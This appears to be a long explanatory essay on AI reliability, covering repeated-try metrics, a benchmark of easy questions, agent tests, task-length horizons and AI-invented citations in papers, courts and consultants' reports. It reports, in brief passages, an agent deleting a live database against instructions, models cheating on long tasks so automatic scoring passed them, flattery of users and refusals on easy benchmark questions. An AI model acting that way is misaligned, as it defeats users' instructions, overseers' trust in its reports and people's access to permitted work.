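Suppose a clerk gives a chatbot an invoice every Monday and asks for the total. If the chatbot gets it right on 97 Mondays out of 100, it can add up an invoice, but the clerk still has to check every total. The chatbot lacks the reliability that Marcus's forecast was about.

Testers separate the two ideas with three measures. If a model has a chance p of being right on each try, and the tries are independent, then:

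- pass@1 = p, the chance of being right on a single try;
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance of being right at least once in k tries;
- pass^k = pᵏ, the chance of being right on all k tries.

If a model has a 0.97 chance of being right on each independent try, the chance that at least one of four tries is right (pass@4) is 99.9999%, and the chance that all four are right (pass^4) is 88.5%. Pass@k is the relevant measure for a mathematician who can discard failed attempts using a proof checker, while pass^k is the relevant one for a clerk who acts on every answer.

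These formulas work only if the tries are independent. A model could also average 97% by always getting the same 97 of 100 questions right and the other three wrong. Its pass^4 and pass@4 would both be 97%, because repeating a question never changes the result.

### A hundred steps in a row

A common argument against AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser, is that small error rates compound over many steps, as they do in long Tower of Hanoi solutions. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and one wrong step ruins the task, it will complete a hundred steps only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the example of twenty steps at 95% each, which succeed 36% of the time.

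The argument assumes that errors are independent. If one step in a hundred is wrong, a hundred-step task contains one error on average. Without independence, the success rate could be anywhere from 0%, if every task contained exactly one error, to 99%, if all the errors fell in one task out of a hundred.

It also assumes that errors are never corrected. A programmer who mistypes a variable name sees an error message and fixes it, and agents can do the same. If an agent made a mistake on one step in a hundred but repaired nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand would stay wrong, and it would complete about 90% of hundred-step tasks.

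### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a test of reliability on easy questions (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark of expert-level questions. One prompt shows a neon sign in letters of several colours and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

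*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts in 136 families of four, 79 of which use images. Each family has an original prompt and three variants that change the names, the order of the clauses or the picture but require the same skill. The team ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models, without search or other tools, and another model marked the answers.

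To pass a family, a model must answer each of its four prompts correctly four times, so all sixteen answers must be right. The team estimated the chance of this from six runs of each prompt. If c of the six runs were right, the chance that four of the six, chosen at random, are all right is C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4), where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. The family's score is the product of these chances for its four prompts. One wrong answer among a family's 24 runs therefore lowers its score from 100% to 33%, and a second wrong answer on the same prompt lowers it to 7%.

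The table shows eight of the 18 models, each at its highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all four tries at a prompt | Right on all sixteen tries at a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
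| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single tries right but averaged 85.8% on whole families. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29 points behind on families. (Part of its deficit came from refusals. Its safety filters blocked 1.6% of its answers, which cost it 4.4 points.)

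The errors were also far from independent. If Astra's errors were independent, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would let it pass about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70), but it passed 92.4%. It was right at least once in four tries on 97.9% of the prompts and right all four times on 97.5%, so most of its wrong answers came from about a dozen prompts that it almost never got right. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, those two figures were 83.6% and 52.6%, so it often got a prompt right on one run and wrong on another.

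Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because the best ones succeeded at least once in nearly every family. This test of ability is generous because one right answer to any of a family's four prompts is enough. If Astra solved three prompts every time but could not solve the fourth, the family would still count as within its ability. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on families came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six runs, and the other half from inconsistency between runs.

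### What extra reasoning fixed

Mistakes in visual perception, such as reading 35 minutes as 25 on the railway timetable, made up 73% of the wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes, and a second model put the share of visual errors at 72%. That share is high partly because 58% of the prompts include an image. Only 8% of wrong answers came from solving the familiar version of an altered puzzle or accepting a false premise, the kind of mistake the car wash question provokes.

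Longer reasoning helped most with text and symbols. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, the share of mathematical and symbolic families it passed rose from 55% to 97.5%, but the share of vision families rose only from 67% to 70%. Across the 18 models, extra reasoning added an average of 28.5 points on prompts with strict rules about the form of the answer and 1.9 points on counting objects. This is probably because a model can reread a list it has sorted and find a mistake, but if it sees four mugs in a picture as five, further reasoning starts from the wrong number.

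Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 8% of the families with no reasoning, 37% with low effort and 45% with high effort. But Gemini 4 Neon did about as well at low effort as at its highest setting, where it used more than twelve times as many tokens. A user who needs an accurate count from a photograph would probably gain more from a different model or a closer picture than from a higher reasoning setting.

### How the prompts were chosen

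The exam's scores do not measure how often models fail at easy tasks in daily life. The team kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models available in spring 2026 failed it at least once in four tries. They applied a similar rule to the variants, with two newer models added. This removed the easy questions that every model answered correctly each time, so a model with a 2% error rate on the exam could have a much lower rate on ordinary easy questions, though the exam doesn't show how much lower.

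This selection also complicates comparisons over time, because it lowers the scores of the models used to make it. GPT-5.5, one of those models, passed 52% of the families. GPT-5.6 Sol is a fairer starting point because it was not used in the selection. It passed 54%, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, passed 92%. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had reported on GPT-5.6 Sol in June, so OpenAI's best score on these prompts rose 38 points in about five months.

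A few prompts may be faulty or harder than they look. In one family of prompts about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of its 108 runs gave wrong answers. The other three prompts together produced 11 wrong answers. The team had checked that variant by hand and found it sound, but their human volunteers tried only the original prompts, so it is unknown how people would do on it.

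### Agents

Reliability matters more for an agent because it acts on its answers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples, including an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite being told not to. The paper divides reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to faults and rewording, predictability (whether an agent's confidence shows when it is likely to fail) and safety (how much harm its failures do).

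Researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general office and research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each model did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions and made tools fail at random. Over those two years, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the general ones.

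Most agents coped well when a tool failed, which supports the objection that agents can recover from errors. But a failed tool usually returns an error message, unlike an agent's own mistake, and the agents were poor at telling when they had made one. On the general tasks, their stated confidence separated successes from failures no better than before, and in some of the newest models it did so less well. The agents were also sensitive to wording, so one might handle "cancel my subscription" and fail on "end my plan".

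Part of the stagnation comes from the definition of consistency. For a task on which an agent succeeds with frequency p, the consistency score is (2p − 1)². An agent that fails all five runs scores 1, the same as one that succeeds on all five. If a newer version of the failing agent succeeds on four runs out of five, its score drops to 0.36, even though it is the better agent. Rabanser and colleagues chose reliability measures that do not depend on accuracy so that they could study the two separately. That choice is reasonable, but it means that an agent's reliability score can stay flat even as it does the whole job correctly much more often.

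The length of tasks that agents can finish has grown quickly, even when they are held to a higher success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ranks tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a human expert. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed four times out of five. The GPT-5 figures below come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and the others come from Metavert, which took them from METR's data. The last column is calculated from these figures.

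| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2.3 hours | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

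Between GPT-5 and the early Mythos Preview, the 50% and 80% horizons both grew about sevenfold, though the comparison is rough because METR enlarged its set of tasks in between. The 80% horizon remained several times shorter than the 50% horizon, so an employer who wants four successes out of five must still assign much shorter tasks than the 50% horizon suggests, but the length of those tasks is growing about as fast.

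The ratios also test the compounding argument. If failures struck at a constant rate per minute of human work, the 50% horizon would always be 3.1 times the 80% horizon (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.8). Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 49 minutes would then imply a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours, but METR's estimate is nearly twice that. All six ratios are above 3.1, so success falls off more slowly on long tasks than simple compounding predicts. One reason is that tasks differ in kind as well as in length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

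These estimates are imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, which is wide because METR had few tasks that long. The curve relating success to task length is also open to question. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, for tasks that take a person between two and 30 minutes, the time needed barely predicts how hard the task is for AI. A model could therefore go from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon with little real improvement, while going from 30 minutes to five hours would take far more.

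METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Extending its curve for Claude Opus 4.5 to 99% gives a horizon of less than a minute, but Fithian's result is a good reason not to trust the curve for tasks that short.

METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Anyone who used the compounding argument in early 2025 to predict that agents would stall at tasks of an hour or two would have been wrong within a year.

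### Errors by people

Whether errors limit a model's use depends partly on the alternative, which is usually a person. In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that models probably hallucinate less than people do, but in more surprising ways, TechCrunch reported. He added that the comparison depends on how one measures hallucination.

Humanity's First Exam offers some evidence for both halves of the remark. Four people tried each original prompt once, with pen and paper but no calculator or search engine. They were right 90.8% of the time on the prompts in the final exam, and the 18 models averaged about 90% on the same set. The selection favoured the people, because the team discarded any prompt that fewer than three of the four had solved, as well as any that no model had failed. Across all the candidate prompts, people were right only 80.3% of the time. People also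 made things up, and three out of four named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

The volunteers did not have to answer sixteen times. If a person's errors were independent, someone who is right 90.8% of the time would pass only 21% of the families. But people's errors, like Astra's, are probably concentrated on particular prompts. The exam therefore does not show that people are more reliable than the best models, although its easy questions may give that impression.

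It does show that people and models fail at different things. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects and reading text in pictures, where the models were weakest. A supervisor used to human mistakes may therefore look for model errors in the wrong place. For example, a warehouse manager might recheck the arithmetic in a stock report but not recount the boxes in the photograph. But a person and a model working together can also catch more of each other's mistakes than two people with the same weaknesses.

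*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* that compared the company's system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who had reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

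The system was still wrong in one emergency case out of five, though the physicians were wrong in more than half. But accuracy does not measure how dangerous the wrong diagnoses were, since mistaking one mild virus for another counts the same as missing a heart attack. A doctor with a difficult patient can also call in a specialist or ask the patient to come back the next day. The result therefore strongly supports giving doctors such a system, but provides weaker support for letting it treat patients alone.

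### When an error rate blocks use

A simple rule combines the cost of a missed error with the chance that a check will catch it. Ignoring the time needed to redo bad work, using a model is worthwhile when

T > C + e × (1 − d) × H

where T is the time the model saves, C is the time spent checking its work, e is its error rate, d is the share of errors that the check catches, and H is the harm from a missed error, expressed in the same units of time.

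Suppose a model saves 60 minutes on a report, checking takes 10 minutes, the error rate is 5%, and a missed error takes 25 hours (1,500 minutes) to fix. If the check catches 80% of the errors, checking and fixing missed errors take an average of 10 + 0.05 × 0.2 × 1,500 = 25 minutes per report, so the model is worth using. If the errors are so plausible that the check catches only 20%, the average rises to 70 minutes at the same error rate, and the model is not worth using.

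The rule so far assumes that the person who would otherwise write the report never makes mistakes. If that person makes an uncaught mistake in 3% of reports, writing by hand takes 60 minutes of work plus an expected loss of 45 minutes from mistakes, so the model is worth using even with the poor check.

Some mistakes are so serious that only a very low error rate is acceptable. Rabanser and colleagues note that the American aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Ordinary benchmarks could not show that an AI system met such a standard. On Humanity's First Exam, for example, each model gave 3,264 answers. Even if a model had made no mistakes and its answers had been independent, the result would show with 95% confidence only that its error rate was below about one in a thousand.

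Checking is easy when a program can do it, as with code that has good tests, but work that requires judgment has no such test. METR's November update included some work of this kind, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new evaluations of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. An expert has to read the results of such work closely, which can take much of the time the model was supposed to save.

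Automatic checks can also pass bad work. Metavert reports that METR reviewed runs its software had scored as successes on tasks of more than eight hours, and judged at least 16% of those runs illegitimate because the model had cheated.

The most damaging errors look like correct answers. Unlike a garbled sentence or a crashed program, a count that is off by one gives the user no sign that something is wrong. In Humanity's First Exam, 40% of failures were near misses of this kind. The models seldom hedged when they were wrong. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of their failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues did not count how often the models hedged when they were right, so it is unclear whether even Anthropic's hedges would help a user find the errors. In the airline tests, agents' most common violation was charging or refunding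 the wrong amount, which a customer may not notice until they check their bank statement.

Asking the same question again would help catch errors by Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which often changes its answers, but would do little for GPT-6.2 Astra, which mostly fails the same prompts every time. Asking a different company's model may help less than expected, because many models tended to fail the same prompts in Humanity's First Exam. As models become more consistent, repetition reveals a smaller share of the remaining errors, and a user has to check the answer against something outside the model, such as the photograph, the bank statement or, for a lawyer citing a case, the court's records.

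## Invented citations in courts, journals and reports

Invented citations are the easiest confabulations to count outside the laboratory, because a legal or scientific citation gives enough detail for anyone to check whether the case or paper exists. The counts have risen steeply since 2023, although the best of the newest models hardly ever invent a citation when researchers test them.

### 111 million references

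Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the largest count in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. Most of the papers were preprints, which authors post online before peer review, from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The rest were a random tenth of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journals.

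A program extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in two large scholarly catalogues, allowing for small differences in spelling. It found 95.1% of them. Many of the others were not academic works or had badly extracted titles. After a small OpenAI model removed the non-academic items and corrected the titles, 1.54% still had no match. The team looked these up in Google Scholar and accepted a reference as real if they found a clear match or if several papers cited a work with the same title.

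Some real works are missing from every catalogue, and people were getting references wrong long before ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the share of untraceable references up to late 2022, a period when it was fairly stable, and attributed only the later rise to language models. For example, if 10 references in 1,000 were untraceable in 2021 and 14 in 2025, the method would count four of the 14 as invented but would not identify which four.

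By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. That was about 12,700 invented references in one month, nearly two-thirds of them in PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues put the total for 2025 at 146,932. That figure is less exact than it looks, because they projected the last four months by assuming the trend continued and used a sample for PubMed Central.

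The team calls the estimate conservative, with good reason. A citation passes the check if it has a real title but made-up authors or a made-up journal, or if its title is invented but several papers have copied it. The team also found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because papers cite them.

Few of the affected papers had mostly invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references untraceable rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half untraceable rose by only 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues think that authors ask a model for references, receive a mixture of real and invented ones, and use some without checking them all. Invented references were most common in social science and computer science, and in fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing. Small teams and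 newcomers also had more of them. Last authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers.

Screening catches only a minority. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had a high rate of invented references, 2.2% by August 2025, but the moderators do not check reference lists systematically, and an estimated 78.8% of the inventions got through. The team also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references into journals. After editing and peer review, 85.3% of those references were still there. (Some may be real but obscure works that an editor was right to leave in.)

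A second audit, published in *The Lancet*, used a stricter test. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the two audits. The *Lancet* team checked only references with a permanent identifier, such as a DOI, and counted one as fabricated if the identifier didn't match the cited work and the title could not be found anywhere. On this test, one biomedical paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues' figures imply at least one paper in fifty by 2025. The gap is large because the stricter test misses invented references that have no identifier, but both audits found a steep rise.

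The *Lancet* figures also suggest that the rise continued into 2026. So does a much smaller count in *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which reports three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a leading conference on computing education and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

### Court filings and consultants' reports

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting court decisions about AI-invented material. His public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. The material is usually a fake citation, but it may be a false quotation or a misdescribed case. With a few exceptions, he leaves out mere allegations, and he can't include fakes that nobody noticed.

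The database contained 116 cases in late May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and 719 by January 2026 (Social Science Space, 2026). By mid-May it had 1,455. In November it had 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* in the American Bar Association's magazine (Robert, 2026).

A running total can only go up, so the quarterly figures are more informative. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he largely credits better models and tools for the decline. Part of the decline may appear only because some cases are added to the database late. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the November total leaves about 940 from earlier years, over 200 more than the database contained in January, so many decisions from 2025 must have been added late. The same will probably happen with the third quarter of 2026, and 86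 late additions would bring it level with the first.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in 2026 by early October. The list includes warnings as well as punishments, and only 116 of the lawyers' cases led to a professional sanction.

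The most famous case is still *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal judge in New York decided in June 2023. According to Charlotin's summary, the airline Avianca had asked the court to dismiss a personal injury claim. The claimant's lawyers, whose research subscription gave them little access to federal cases, used ChatGPT to find precedents for their reply. At least six of the decisions they cited did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the court and Avianca challenged the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written and which contained more false citations.

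Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith because, after the problem came up, they made misleading statements to the court instead of admitting it.

Some later penalties have been heavier. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected their filing. The largest sum that Vaquill found in a case involving an American lawyer was about $110,000, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Someone had deleted fake cases from the filings but kept the accompanying statements of law, and the court called this a coverup.

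Consultants have made similar mistakes. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to a government department after a university researcher found that it cited works that do not exist, the Associated Press reported. The following June, Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI…* that KPMG, another big accounting firm, had the same problem. These cases came to light because the reports were public. Outsiders cannot count the false references in the many reports that only clients see.

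### Why the counts rose while models improved

Tests of the newest models seem to contradict these counts. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on questions about Thai law and had them cite statutes from memory. The 13 proprietary models invented almost no citations. Several small open models did far worse. Qwen3-8B invented 19% of the sections it cited, and the models in one Thai family invented between 2% and 24%. Statutes are probably easier to cite correctly than court decisions, because there are fewer of them and other texts quote them often.

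Models offered for free have a less even record. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT. They asked for 92 American legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. About 25% of those from the oldest models, versions of GPT-3.5, were false, meaning the case didn't exist or the reference belonged to a different case. The rate fell to 1.2% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 but rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. One possible reason for the rise is that the early models mostly cited landmark cases, while later ones cited more cases and less famous ones.

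Even a large drop in a model's error rate doesn't guarantee fewer errors in print:

invented references in print = references people take from models × share the model invented × share that nobody removed

If the share of references that a model invents drops from 25% to 5% while people ask for ten times as many, the number of invented references doubles.

Greater use of AI is the best-supported explanation for the rise in invented citations. Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 civil lawsuits they studied in two Californian counties, excluding debt collection, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. Zhao and colleagues' link between AI writing and invented references also supports this explanation. Invented references in science began their steepest rise in mid-2024, when the free version of ChatGPT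 was at its most accurate in Liu and colleagues' test, so a worsening model is an unlikely cause of that rise, though legal and scientific citations may differ.

Each audit of scientific papers applied the same test to every year, so better detection cannot explain the trend in science. It could explain part of the trend in courts, because judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for. Charlotin also started his database in 2025, so he was more likely to hear about cases from that year than from 2023.

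The delay between writing and publication must explain some of the rise in journals. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 published evaluations of language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared. These are studies of models, not papers written with their help, but they suggest that a journal article from early 2026 could easily contain references invented by a model from 2024. Delay is a poor explanation for the rise on arXiv, where papers usually appear within days.

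The records usually don't identify which model invented a citation. In 466 of the 587 entries for American lawyers, the database lists the tool only as "implied" or "unidentified". When a court did name a tool, it was most often ChatGPT, without enough detail to tell an old version from a new one. Between 30 and 40 entries named products sold specifically to lawyers. Scientific papers seldom reveal which model supplied a reference. The laboratory tests give good reason to suspect older and cheaper models, but nobody knows what share of the fake citations came from them.

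No one can tell how many of the fakes came from models working without search, either. A model that looks up a title before citing it should invent fewer, but Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search may have contributed to the rise by making it easy to generate citations automatically. The 2024 test of legal research tools also showed that search does not prevent all errors. In 2026 a senior prosecutor in England cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. The Guardian understood that it came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, according to the report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

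Charlotin's explanation for the decline in court cases during 2026 is plausible but hard to test. Lawyers may be checking more carefully, but the errors may also be getting harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court as saying that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law, which looking up the case's name would not expose.

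None of these counts gives an error rate per use. On arXiv, about 0.39% of references in August 2025 were invented. If authors took one reference in twenty from a model and checked none of them, the model invented about 8% of the references it supplied. If they took half their references from a model, again without checking, the figure would be under 1%. Nobody knows which share is closer to the truth, or how many invented references authors caught and deleted before submitting.

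Many uses of a chatbot involve no citations. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined 3,030 answers from ten commercial models to prompts that did not ask for references, and found no formal citations in any of them. The court figures are also small beside the amount of litigation. Liu and colleagues note in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that American federal courts had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025. Charlotin told Robert that he does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered", though he can only judge the ones that somebody caught.

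### Who has to check

An invented citation gets into print only if a model makes it up and a person passes it on. The person's part is often easier to prevent, since looking up a title takes about a minute, but checking every reference in thousands of papers is harder. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports that the organisers of ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, ran submissions through an automatic checker and rejected papers with confirmed fakes, but that there were many false alarms.

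False alarms are a serious problem because real references are so much more common than invented ones. In the *HALLMARK* tests, Claude Opus 4.7, working from memory, recognised 91% of false references but also flagged 15% of real ones. Among 10,000 references with 40 inventions, about the rate on arXiv, it would catch 36 of them and wrongly flag over 1,500 real works. The best system in the tests looked references up in databases first and used a language model for the doubtful ones. It would catch all or nearly all of the 40, with about 370 false alarms, though it may do less well elsewhere because its makers also designed the tests. A person would still have to check every flagged reference, but that is far less work than checking all 10,000.

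People without lawyers are in a worse position to catch invented citations than a conference organiser is. They often can't afford the commercial databases that hold many American decisions, and courts have noted that they may not know a chatbot can invent a case. Liu and colleagues want courts to warn these litigants and to make decisions free to read. They also want companies to build citation checks into the free versions of their chatbots, which would shift some of the checking from users to developers.

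In *Mata* and the cases that followed it, courts held whoever signed the filing responsible. A German court has held the company that runs the AI responsible, though for a false accusation rather than a false citation. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that on 28 May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich issued an interim injunction against Google over its AI Overviews. The summaries had wrongly linked two publishing companies to subscription scams. The court found that Google's system had confused the publishers with other firms, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

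Earlier German rulings had protected search engines from direct liability for the pages they list. The Munich court decided that this protection does not cover AI Overviews, because they contain new text that Google's system writes. Google replied that the summaries can miss context, as ordinary search results can, and that people can "dig deeper and verify", The Decoder (2026) reported. The court had already rejected that argument. In mid-June Google was preparing to appeal.

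## How long known failures last, and how the forecast scored

A failure persists if newly released models still show it on a chosen test, above a chosen rate, on a chosen date. Someone has to choose the failure, test, rate and date before looking at any results. The forecast "Hallucinations will continue" names only the failure. An example that specifies all four is "On 31 December 2025, every chatbot on sale will invent more than a tenth of the references in a short literature review", which anyone could check in a few days with a library catalogue.

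### "Strawberry" and counting

Chatbots used to be notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". A model receives the word as tokens, not as ten letters, so it can't count the letters directly. Newer models almost always give the right answer, three, according to Губайловский's article on the Russian site TechInsider, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more").

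A correct answer to one famous example is weak evidence that a kind of failure has gone, because a developer can train a model on that answer. Models must also pass examples that nobody could have prepared them for. Whether the failure has gone also depends on how broadly it is defined. Models now rarely miscount letters, but miscounted objects still made up 23% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam in November 2026. Testers need to fix the definition before they see the results, because they could otherwise widen it to claim that the failure persists or narrow it to claim that it is solved. They also need a rule for selecting new examples. If they try many questions and publish only those that models fail, as Wu and colleagues did on purpose after the car wash question, the failure will look permanent however rare it becomes.

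*2025 in AI predictions* reviews old forecasts, including one that Jessica Taylor made in 2023 about a puzzle that asks for a sequence of twenty words in which certain words repeat two or three times in a row. She would not have been surprised if models had solved that exact puzzle by 2025, but she thought they would probably still fail at something similar that was easy for humans. She later marked herself wrong and wrote that she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models. Another judge might have scored her forecast more favorably, because Humanity's First Exam consists of questions that most of its volunteers could answer and some 2026 models could not. The score depends on how closely a task must resemble the original puzzle to count as similar.

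### Fifty findings, tested again

The most direct evidence on persistence comes from Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. The two Stanford researchers took 50 widely cited findings about language models, published between late 2022 and late 2025, and repeated each on newer models. Their panel had 20 models, large and small, which eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding they compared the old and new effects:

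e = effect in the newer model ÷ effect in the original paper

An e of 1 means that the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means that it has gone. Queen and Zou fitted a trend line of e against the models' release dates, then read off its value for 30 September 2026. They classed a finding as expired if that value was 0.2 or less. A failure that affected 40% of answers in the original paper would expire once the fitted rate dropped to 8%.

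| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters; arithmetic in other number bases; missing facts in the middle of a long text; inventing citations; abandoning a right answer when the user objects |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Confabulation on niche subjects; invented software packages; questions that need two facts in a row; following instructions over several turns |
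| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring a model's own writing when it acts as judge; praise that follows the user's preference; uneven "random" numbers |

Five of the nine findings about reasoning had expired, a slightly higher share than among the rest (17 of 41). With only nine findings, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Most of the expired findings describe things that models once couldn't do. Those that persisted or grew mostly describe preferences, and training that improves a model's arithmetic doesn't obviously make it a fairer judge of its own writing. Some training may make preferences worse. Губайловский recalls that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the chatbot had begun to praise almost any idea, and that the company attributed the problem to its reliance on users' immediate ratings.

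The confabulation findings fit Kalai and Vempala's theory. Confabulation persists in niche subjects, which are full of the one-off facts that their bound covers. Invented citations have nearly disappeared, and journal articles mostly fall outside the bound. But the theory isn't the only possible explanation, because fake citations had embarrassed developers in many court cases and given them an unusually strong reason to work on the problem.

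### References from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1

In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, write short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a reference, although some other models in the study still invented references. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about Queen and Zou's study, Turner (2026) reads the study's chart as showing that the leading models' rates of fake citations were at or close to zero, and adds that any rate above zero is too high.

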